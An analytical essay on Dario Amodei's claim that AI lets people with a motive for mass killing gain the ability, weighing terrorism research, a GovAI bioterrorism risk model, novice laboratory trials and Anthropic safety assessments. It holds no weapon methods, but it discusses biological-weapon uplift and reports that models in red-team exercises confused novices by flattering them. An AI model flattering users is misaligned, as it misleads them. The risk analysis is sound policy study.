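# Dario Amodei's argument that AI breaks the link between the ability and the motive to kill on a mass scale

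## What Amodei said, and where

Few people have ever had both the ability and the desire to kill on a mass scale. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that this has protected humanity. He fears that AI will give expert ability to people who so far have had only the desire, and that one of them will eventually carry out an attack.

Amodei studied physics and then biophysics, became vice president of research at OpenAI, and left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. His main example is biology, where a single release of a contagious agent could in principle kill millions. He has made the case in Senate testimony, in interviews and in a long essay, and the wording has changed a good deal along the way. Set out in steps, the mature version has four premises:

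1. Killing on a mass scale needs both ability and motive. Ability means the knowledge, skill, discipline and resources to carry out such an attack, and motive means the wish to carry one out.
2. Ability and motive rarely meet in one person.
3. AI supplies the ability to people who lack it.
4. Some people who have the motive will use that help.

Amodei usually takes premise 2 to mean that people with the ability are less likely than others to have the motive, which is a negative correlation. On a weaker reading, few people have both simply because each is rare. If one person in a hundred thousand has the ability and one in a hundred thousand has the motive, then by chance alone one person in ten billion would have both.

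### From the Senate testimony to the essay

In 2023 Amodei discussed ability alone. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, for a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI regulation on 25 July, Amodei (2023) focused on what he called medium-term risks, those two to three years away. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. Amodei wrote that some of the steps depend on specialised knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of the day could fill in a few of those steps, but unreliably. Extrapolating, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards to stop models from giving dangerous help.

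Amodei uses the phrase "greatly widen" twice in the testimony, once about the set of people who can "wreak havoc" and once about the range of actors with the technical capability to mount a large biological attack. Both sentences are about how many people are capable, and he doesn't consider in either how many of them would want to attack anyone, or whether skill and malice tend to go together. He does mention "bad actors", but as people who might steal a model, build their own or repurpose an open one.

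He did not add the point aloud either. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a lightly edited record of the hearing, Amodei calls the need for rare expertise "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". That wording allows for other protections, but he did not name any. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who testified beside him, came closer to the later argument when he said that bad actors would not need strong expertise to exploit capable open models. At the end of the session, Amodei told the senators to aim at 2025 or 2026 for the biological risks, with "some chance" of 2024.

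Reuters described the people AI might help as both unskilled and malevolent before Amodei did. *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported him as saying that AI could help "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors" develop biological weapons. That phrase is Reuters' paraphrase, and Amodei's opening statement had referred only to "many more actors".

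Two weeks later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei to make the forecast concrete. Amodei said that people had misunderstood it. He was worried less about a model reciting alarming facts that anyone could look up than about a model helping with a long process, some steps of which depend on unwritten practical know-how, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Models mostly could not supply that know-how yet, and when they could they sometimes made things up, which he described as "the thing that's keeping us safe". He was also looser about the odds than he had been in the Senate, saying that trouble within two or three years "could be 50-50". By August 2023 he had named two protections, scarce expertise and unreliable models, both of which better models would erode. His account of bioterrorism still did not address who would want to commit it.

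In April 2024, Amodei used wording that later appeared in the weapons argument, but he was discussing AI persuasion. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that on the internet, muddled, ungrammatical writing tends to go with false claims and clear writing with truer ones. A model writes just as well when it is told to deceive. AI "unfortunately breaks that correlation", he said, according to a blog's copy of the interview, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. As in the weapons argument, a quality that used to be hard to achieve has served as a rough screen against something bad, and AI makes it easy to achieve. But the remark is about prose and truth, so dating the weapons argument from it would put the argument too early. On biology, he told Klein that models gave only a small uplift over a Google search. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful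 task, compared with other tools.

The earliest full statement found is from a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, about 55:59 to 57:21). Fridman had asked about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for adding protections as its models grow more capable, and Amodei began with the risks the policy is meant to address. He said humanity "has been protected" because the overlap between "really smart, well-educated people" and people who want to do something horrific has generally been small. He argued that someone with a doctorate in the relevant field and a well-paying job would have little reason to risk their life, legacy and reputation, even if they were completely evil. If many more people were willing to do so, he said, the world would be much more dangerous, and he worried that "AI could break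 that correlation".

Amodei's imagined expert holds back because there is so much to lose, whatever the expert may privately feel. If that is the only reason, the protection depends on skilled people having lives they want to keep, and it does nothing to restrain a person with no career and no reputation. Amodei only implied the last premise, that newly capable people would go through with an attack. He said he had "serious worries" but gave no reason to think they would. He also recalled his Senate forecast, said that things had "proceeded apace" since, and acknowledged that AI might never present such catastrophes.

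Four months later, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* on 10 March 2025, he explained AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter protections that Anthropic began applying to its models later that year. He said they are needed for a model that could let an unskilled person do things that today require something like a doctorate in virology, simply by following the model's instructions. Without safeguards, he said, the number of people able to do such things would go from "the ten thousands" to "the tens of millions", but he did not discuss motive in that answer.

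For a rough calculation from those figures, suppose that 30,000 people are capable today, that 30 million will be once an unguarded model is available, and, purely for illustration, that one expert in a million has the motive. The expected number of people with both the ability and the motive is now 0.03. With the model available, it rises to 30 if the newcomers are as likely as the experts to have the motive, and to about 300 if they are ten times as likely. In this example, the growth in the number of capable people increases the danger a thousandfold, and a negative correlation between ability and motive increases it a further tenfold. Amodei's argument could therefore hold even if virologists were as likely as everyone else to have the motive.

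Amodei made this argument most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026. The essay is about "powerful AI", by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and able to work on their own for days or weeks. In the second section, he supposes that such systems do what people ask and that anyone can rent one. His concern there is with individuals and very small groups that have no state or large organisation behind them. He discusses governments separately.

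In the Fridman interview, Amodei described experts who could carry out a mass attack but don't. The essay adds people who want to but can't. A "disturbed loner" can carry out a school shooting, Amodei writes, but probably cannot build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. With AI, that loner "will now be elevated to the capability level of the PhD virologist". Amodei also adds a "stable and disciplined personality" to his earlier reasons why experts seldom turn to mass murder, which were that they have promising careers and a lot to lose.

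Amodei said in 2024 that AI "could" break the correlation and in 2026 that it "will", although the 2026 essay opens with a warning that nothing in it should convey certainty. He states the correlation itself more cautiously than before, saying that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". It is odd to predict so firmly the end of a pattern that he only thinks may exist. This weakens his argument less than it might, because he also holds the simpler view that only a small set of highly trained people have the ability, which is enough to start the argument.

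In the essay, Amodei also describes the help more clearly, comparing it to technical support that walks an ordinary person through a complicated repair, but over weeks or months. He extends the worry to any field where great destruction is possible but takes skill and discipline, and adds that AI might let people who already have the expertise do more harm.

He argues for the last premise at length only here. He suspects that the number of malicious but otherwise average people is large, and that if they have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he argues that the risk adds up across millions of people and several years.

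The essay appeared two and a half years into the two-to-three-year forecast. In it, Amodei wrote that models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process. This falls slightly short of the forecast, since in 2023 he had spoken of models filling in every missing piece. It is further from the case of the disturbed loner, because someone who has finished a technical degree has already shown some of the discipline the loner is supposed to lack.

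### Joy and Bostrom

The essay's section on destruction takes its title, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 article in *Wired* magazine, Joy wrote that the nuclear weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials and protected information, and that chemical and biological programmes had needed large-scale activity. He argued that the twenty-first-century technologies of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so they would put new kinds of abuse within reach of individuals and small groups.

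Amodei takes Joy to be saying that mass destruction requires both motive and ability. This reading is generous, because the lines he quotes are almost entirely about means. Motive appears only in the phrase "extreme individuals", and nothing in the lines suggests that people who have the means are unusually unlikely to want to use them. Joy also stresses materials and facilities as the barrier, while Amodei stresses trained skill. Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out and says it affected him profoundly, but he finds it too pessimistic and rejects its remedy of "relinquishment", which means giving up whole areas of technology.

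The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the people in the last premise the "apocalyptic residual". In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he considered what would happen if some discovery made mass destruction easy, for instance if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Bostrom argued that because human motives vary widely, a large population will contain some actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Once the means are easy enough, the size of this group hardly matters, as long as it has at least one member. Amodei reasons the same way when he writes that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". Bostrom's argument is simpler because it doesn't assume a negative correlation between ability and motive, but it also explains less about why the world has been fairly safe so far.

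### A misleading quotation

Some readers will have first read about the essay in Axios' news column *Behind the Curtain*, whose writers had an advance copy. The column joins several of Amodei's sentences into one quotation under the label "Rising terror threat", with ellipses marking the cuts. The quotation begins with evidence that many terrorists "are at least relatively well-educated" and goes directly to his fear about biology.

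The opening words of Axios's quotation come from a footnote, where Amodei says the education of terrorists "might seem to contradict" his claim about ability and motive, then explains why he thinks it doesn't. Axios cut the second half of that sentence and the whole explanation, then joined the first half to the main text. The result suggests that he is warning about educated terrorists, but the new danger he describes comes from people without that education.

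Axios also cuts the same quotation in a way that makes an objection read as a warning. It quotes Amodei on "disturbed individuals" whose behaviour is "unpredictable and irrational". In the essay, those words are part of his account of what he considers the best objection to his own view, that the people who stand to gain most from AI's help may never try to use it. The column keeps his remark that unskilled attackers would benefit most and his bet against an immediate attack. It leaves out his claim that ability and motive seldom occur in the same person, and with it his explanation of why helping the unskilled would be so dangerous.

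## Whether skilled people are less likely to want mass killing

The two readings of Amodei's second premise, that ability and motive are each rare and that they are negatively correlated, are easy to confuse with a third claim: that AI will end whatever protection this gives, by handing the ability to almost anyone. His argument doesn't need all three, and a simple formula shows why:

*expected number of able and willing people = number of able people × share of able people who are willing*

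In a hypothetical population of one million people, 1,000 are able to carry out a mass attack and 100 are willing. If the two traits are independent, one in 10,000 able people is willing, and the expected number of people who are both able and willing is 0.1. If AI then makes a random half of the population able, that half will include about 50 of the 100 willing people, however ability and willingness were related before.

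| Willingness of the able before AI | Expected overlap before AI | Expected overlap after AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times below average | 0.01 | about 50 | 5,000-fold |
| Average | 0.1 | about 50 | 500-fold |
| Ten times above average | 1 | about 50 | 50-fold |

So the argument needs ability to be scarce, above all among people with the motive. It fails if most of the willing are already able. If all 100 willing people were among the original 1,000 able people, AI would add nobody. A negative correlation between ability and motive lowers the number of people who have both before AI, but has almost no effect on the number afterward.

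The example assumes that AI helps people at random, which is unlikely. It may give the most help to people who already have some training, such as the science and engineering graduates Amodei had in mind when he described models' progress by January 2026. Suppose people in the half of the population that becomes able are a tenth as likely to be willing as people in the other half. The able half would then contain about 9 of the 100 willing people instead of 50. That is still a large increase from 0.1, but a negative correlation between skill and willingness, if there is one, would still give some protection for as long as AI helped trained people more than untrained ones.

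### Whether a career deters killing

Amodei expects a negative correlation between ability and motive mainly because experts have a lot to lose. The standard economic theory of crime works the same way. People compare what a crime would bring them with the wages they could earn legally and the penalty they risk, so people with good careers should commit fewer crimes. Krueger and Malečková (2003) reviewed the evidence in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* and reported that this holds for property crime, which is more common among people with low wages or little schooling. Studies of violent crime, including murder, typically find no link with economic opportunity, so a good career seems to deter theft more than killing.

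Amodei's other reason is that the training selects for a stable and disciplined personality. That may well be true, but he offers no evidence for it.

### Why so many terrorists are educated

Many known terrorists are well educated, which counts against the idea that skilled people are unlikely to want mass killing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when several prominent politicians and academics were recommending aid and schooling as remedies for terrorism, Krueger and Malečková studied biographies of 129 fighters from the military wing of Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, who died between 1982 and 1994. Of the 78 whose schooling they could establish, 47% had at least attended secondary school, compared with 38% of Lebanese people of similar age. Palestinian suicide bombers were much more likely than the comparable population to have finished high school and attended college.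 A list of 27 members of the Jewish Underground, which attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s, included teachers, engineers, a chemist and a combat pilot.

Krueger and Malečková call their data "sketchy, incomplete and possibly nonrepresentative", and the Hezbollah result is weaker than it first appears. The fighters were more likely than the general population to have secondary schooling, but about 14% of them had been to university, compared with 15% of the population. Once the analysis controlled for age and region, the link between education and membership was no longer statistically significant. Secondary schooling also falls far short of the skill needed to make a biological weapon.

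Amodei answers the objection in a footnote. If an attack takes great skill, he writes, those who succeed must be skilled, even if skill is unusually rare among people who want to attack. This is a selection effect, because only skilled attackers succeed or attract notice. Suppose 10% of the population has the skill an attack requires, but only 1% of the people who want to carry it out do. Every successful attacker will still be skilled, so a researcher who studied only them could easily and wrongly conclude that skilled people are drawn to terrorism.

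The logic is sound, but it fits these studies poorly, because most of the attacks in them did not take great skill. The Hezbollah fighters most often died attacking military posts. Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker who interviewed nearly 250 Palestinian militants and their associates, put the typical cost of a suicide operation at around $150, excluding payments to the bomber's family. Many people with little schooling could have carried out these attacks.

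Recruitment is a better explanation. A Hamas leader told Hassan that the group's biggest problem was the crowd of young men asking to go on suicide missions, from whom it had to choose a few. Krueger and Malečková suggest that groups prefer educated volunteers because education is a sign of commitment and competence. In Bueno De Mesquita's (2005) mathematical model, in *The Quality of Terror*, people with low ability or little education are the most likely to volunteer, but the organisation screens volunteers for quality, so the people it sends out are neither poor nor uneducated. The model is also consistent with the finding that terrorism tends to go with recessions and a lack of economic opportunity.

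This means there could still be a negative correlation among volunteers, but it does not show that there is one. It also helps little with lone actors, who worry Amodei most. Nobody screens them, so if they turned out to be unusually well educated, recruitment could not be the reason.

Skill may not explain who joins extremist groups. Gambetta and Hertog, in *Engineers of jihad*, found that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals had a background in engineering. Engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where social scientists and humanities students are prominent, even though left-wing groups that set off bombs presumably also needed people who could build things. Some movements seem to attract people from some disciplines for reasons other than skill. If so, there may be no single correlation between ability and motive, and the figure for engineers would be a poor guide to the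 figure for virologists.

Opinion polls largely avoid the selection problem, since respondents don't have to be capable of an attack to take part. Krueger and Malečková used a December 2001 survey of 1,357 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza Strip, in which support for armed attacks on Israeli targets was 72% among illiterate respondents and 86% among those with a secondary education. This is the hardest of their findings to reconcile with Amodei's conjecture. Still, a person can approve of attacks in a national conflict without wanting to carry one out, and very few of those who approved can have wanted to kill millions of people indiscriminately.

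To test the footnote properly, researchers would need data on people who wanted to attack but did not succeed, such as plotters the police arrested early, volunteers whom groups turned away, and people who gave up. If Amodei is right, these people should be less educated than successful attackers of the same age from the same places. Attackers' education levels should also fall as attacks get easier, and he gives school shootings as an example of a crime that takes little ability. It would also help to compare terrorists with peaceful activists from the same movements, because the general population may be the wrong comparison group. Krueger and Malečková suspect that terrorism resembles a violent form of politics, and educated people participate more in politics of every kind.

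### Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo

Amodei gives three cases in which people had both the ability and the motive. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, is suspected of sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei says that such cases become huge stories because they are so unusual.

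The short list is some evidence that few people have both the ability and the motive, but it isn't evidence that skilled people are less willing than others. Amodei's own point about selection applies to his examples, since unskilled people with the same wish would mostly have failed and nobody would have heard of them.

Kaczynski had a doctorate, but it was in mathematics and gave him no means of killing thousands. Intelligence and education are only rough substitutes for the ability to kill on a mass scale, which is the ability that matters in Amodei's argument. Ivins comes much closer to the expert Amodei imagines, with relevant training, a career and a good deal to lose. If he did send the anthrax letters, none of that stopped him, and his work had taught him how to handle the anthrax.

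None of the three attacks used a contagious agent, and Amodei says this is because even these people could not make or obtain one. That is plausible for Kaczynski and for Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to produce biological weapons and failed. But Amodei gives no evidence that this was the reason in Ivins's case, and someone who mails anthrax to chosen addresses may not want to start an epidemic.

In another footnote, Amodei mistakenly calls Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, the leader of the Aum Shinrikyo cult. Its leader was Shoko Asahara, and Endo was one of the scientists who worked for him. The error remains in a later copy of the essay.

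The mistake makes Aum Shinrikyo look like a case of one skilled man who wanted mass death. Its leader, Asahara, provided the purpose but had no scientific training, and followers such as Endo provided the skill. An organisation can therefore bring ability and motive together even when its leader has only the motive. Amodei fears that AI could do for a loner what these scientists did for Asahara. But the scientists' biological work failed, so access to somebody with relevant training was not enough.

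### Righetti's estimate

Righetti (2025) put numbers on both parts of the formula in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, a non-profit AI policy research group. He estimated the yearly chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He counted groups of up to five as lone actors, which includes Kaczynski and Ivins but leaves out Aum Shinrikyo.

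His model multiplies six quantities. The first is the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money. The next three are the share of them who could make a known virus in a lab, the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the lab, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%, and the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million. The table gives his central values for the quantities that differ between groups.

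| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with advanced AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Of these, could overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, today | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
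| Would try in a given year, with advanced AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

(In his own summary tables, Righetti labels the figures for practical obstacles as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped". His calculation treats them as the share who would succeed.)

"Advanced AI" here means a system that, in a controlled trial, would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. It would also help such graduates write an attack plan that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people are capable today (90% interval 23,000 to 405,000), and that the number would rise to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) with advanced AI and no new safeguards. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%), and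 expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, he puts the chance at 1.3% a year and expected deaths at about 50,000.

Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, reviewed the model in spring 2025. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat below Righetti's, and that of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The specialists expected a much smaller increase in the number of capable people, from 75,000 to 350,000. All eleven had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably drew their estimates towards his. Even so, on several questions some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

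The important figures for Amodei's conjecture are how often people in each group attempt mass killing. Righetti puts the rate for biology PhDs at ten times the rate for science and engineering graduates and thirty times the rate for other people. This appears to be the reverse of what Amodei suggests.

The two measure slightly different things, though. Righetti counts only people who have the goal of turning a virus into a weapon and put in at least a month of effort, which leaves out anyone who wants to start a plague but sees no way to do it. His reasons for giving PhDs a higher rate are mostly about opportunity. Biologists are more aware that such a weapon is possible. They are also more likely to succeed, and a person who expects a 20% chance of success after three months has more reason to begin than one who expects a 1% chance after a year. He also mentions Ivins. Biologists could be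 less likely than other people to want mass death and still be more likely to attempt it.

This would mean that untrained people will try more often once AI improves their chances, so Righetti doubles their rate of attempts. The doubling is a judgement, and he has no direct evidence for its size.

There is little evidence for the other rates either. One database contains 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of them appear to have had a science or engineering degree. Such graduates make up roughly a tenth of the people in Righetti's model, so they look heavily over-represented. But the selection effect applies here too, since a plotter with some training is more likely to get far enough to enter a database. Righetti notes that many foiled or abandoned plots never reach the public record. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the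 poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told him the true figure was above ten a year.

Righetti also asked forecasters directly. Both the specialists and the superforecasters in a larger survey thought that biology PhDs were orders of magnitude more likely than other people to attempt mass killing. Righetti found some of their answers unreasonably high and suspected that they had misread the question. The superforecasters who later reviewed the model gave a median rate for science and engineering graduates about three times higher than his.

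On his figures, as in the invented example, the direction of the correlation makes little difference to the risk with advanced AI. With the central values in the table, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of expected attempts today and about a fifth with advanced AI. If PhDs were instead a tenth as likely to try as science and engineering graduates are today, and everything else stayed the same, today's yearly chance of an epidemic would fall from about 0.16% to 0.04%. The chance with advanced AI would fall only from about 1.1% to 0.9%. AI would then multiply the risk by about twenty instead of seven, mostly because today's risk would be lower.

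The number of willing people matters far more than their success rate. Righetti estimates that if science and engineering graduates' success rate in the laboratory rose to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only the rate at which they try rose, to one per million, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. If both rose, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year.

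## Whether AI supplies the skill, and whether people would use it

Righetti's estimates depend heavily on how much AI raises an untrained person's chance of success and on how many people would try, which are also the subjects of Amodei's third and fourth premises. Researchers have run experiments on how much AI helps. The number of people who would try is much harder to study, and Amodei considers doubt about it the best objection to his argument.

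### What Anthropic measured

Amodei says that sceptics of uplift have retreated from one objection to another. In 2023, by his account, they said that Google already had all the necessary information. He replies that this was never true, because much of the practical know-how isn't there, and that by the end of that year models were clearly adding something for some steps. (In April 2024 he still told Ezra Klein that the uplift was small.) The sceptics then said that models offered only theory and couldn't help anyone from start to finish. Amodei answers that by mid-2025, according to Anthropic's measurements, models might have been "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas.

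The closest published figure comes from a trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report issued with those models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, about two and a half times the internet group's score.

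That ratio compares marks for written plans, not the likelihood of making a weapon. All the participants made critical errors. If each of those errors would have made a real attempt fail, no participant had a workable plan, and Opus 4 improved the marks without improving the chance of success. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are much weaker evidence than real-world attempts, which also depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It uses a probabilistic model to estimate the chance of real-world success from the trials, and Amodei may have had that model's output in mind.

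Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's measured uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic considered too close to 2.8 to rule out danger, so it released the model under ASL-3 protections. Because the groups were so small, the true uplift could easily have been above 2.8.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot the company ran in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.) Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, is less of a barrier than many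 experts think. That would weaken one of the protections Amodei described in 2023. It would also leave AI with less to add, at least on easy tasks, because people could manage without it.

### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This appears to be the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), since the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded that trial. Righetti is one of the paper's senior authors.

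From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had a goal, an equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

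The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial's result is not enough to refute Amodei's "doubling or tripling". Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% to finish with it, but far fewer did. By their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

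The trial is better evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of the much stronger AI in Righetti's forecast, which would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. A 95% interval calculated from the trial's counts runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better, so its upper end is below Righetti's threshold. The comparison is loose, because the trial lasted eight weeks and most participants were undergraduates, but the models probably did fall short.

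AI seemed to help people get further. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest gap was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

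They pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main results proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight.

People could do better on single tasks without a noticeable rise in the number who finish the whole sequence. Suppose the three core tasks have independent success rates of 60%, 30% and 30%, so that 5.4% of people complete all three. If AI raises the first rate to 75%, the share who complete all three rises to about 6.8%, which is about one more person in a group of 77.

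These percentages don't measure the share of novices who could make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They also paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and half of the participants came from biological fields. Even so, 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. Ability in Amodei's sense includes discipline and resources, and the trial gave everyone a good deal of both, which a disturbed loner would have to find elsewhere.

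### Why a written test gave a different picture

Models of the same generation already outscore most specialists on a written test. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems that arise in virology laboratories, often with an image to interpret. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, which participants in the laboratory trial could use, outscored 94% of the experts, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the disagreement among biosecurity researchers.

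An expert wrote each question on the test, with the right technical terms and the relevant details, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason for the gap. In their trial, the models often gave wrong answers on the task that involved analysing genetic sequences. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

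Participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at keeping cells alive than lighter ones, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

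Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, gives a reason to take the test seriously all the same. He told Transformer that people may call this knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. A model can hold that many facts without the experience. If he is right, some of what looks like manual skill is information that a model could pass on. Still, the test covers only part of the work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for the test's text-only questions, says that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the capability to misuse biology from start to finish.

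### The models of late 2026

Participants in the trial started with Claude Opus 4 and got Opus 4.1 in the final week. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, so a null result with the two older models is weak evidence about Opus 5.5.

In early 2026, AI models were still poor at helping novices. Transformer reports that in exercises where experts tried to get dangerous help from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement.

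Anthropic now sorts dangerous chemical and biological capabilities into two levels. At CB-1, a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. At CB-2, it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop a new one. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

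CB-1 is close to Amodei's third premise, so by Anthropic's own assessment, AI without safeguards now does roughly what he predicted. But the assessment is partly a precaution. Anthropic first adopted stricter protections because it couldn't rule out such help, and a company can treat a model as dangerous without having seen a novice succeed with it. CB-1 also refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", who have more technical skill than the average malicious person Amodei describes.

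The most detailed recent results concern experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept misjudging which research was relevant and which ideas were new.

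Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he isn't convinced that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump before it happened. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which covers the previous version, also accepted Anthropic's verdict, but objected that the verdict may depend on the subjective judgement of fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of its claims about biology.

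Amodei mentions only briefly that AI might let people with expertise do more harm, but the published evidence for that now looks stronger than the evidence about loners. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

### Whether people would use the help

Amodei concedes that even if AI can guide an untrained person through the whole process, people who want to kill may still not use it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months, and he doubts that most disturbed people have the patience, even with an AI guiding them.

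Amodei adds in a footnote that methods of murder behave like fads. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s as serial killing declined. He knows of no technological change behind the shift and thinks killers were copying one another. If so, making a method easier needn't make it popular. But a first biological attack could make matters much worse by giving later killers someone to copy.

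Amodei calls all this "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed loners can change for any reason or none, he writes, and ideological terrorists will put in a lot of time and effort, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. He also thinks advances in biology may eventually make more selective attacks possible, which would remove one reason for avoiding biological weapons.

The hijackers show that some people who want to kill thousands are patient. But they belonged to an organisation, and organisations can recruit skilled people, so they need AI less than a loner does. A group that fights on behalf of a population also has a reason to avoid a disease that might spread to that population. Aum Shinrikyo had no such scruple and did try biological weapons, so a patient group can be a biological threat, but Amodei's argument is about AI giving the skill to a loner.

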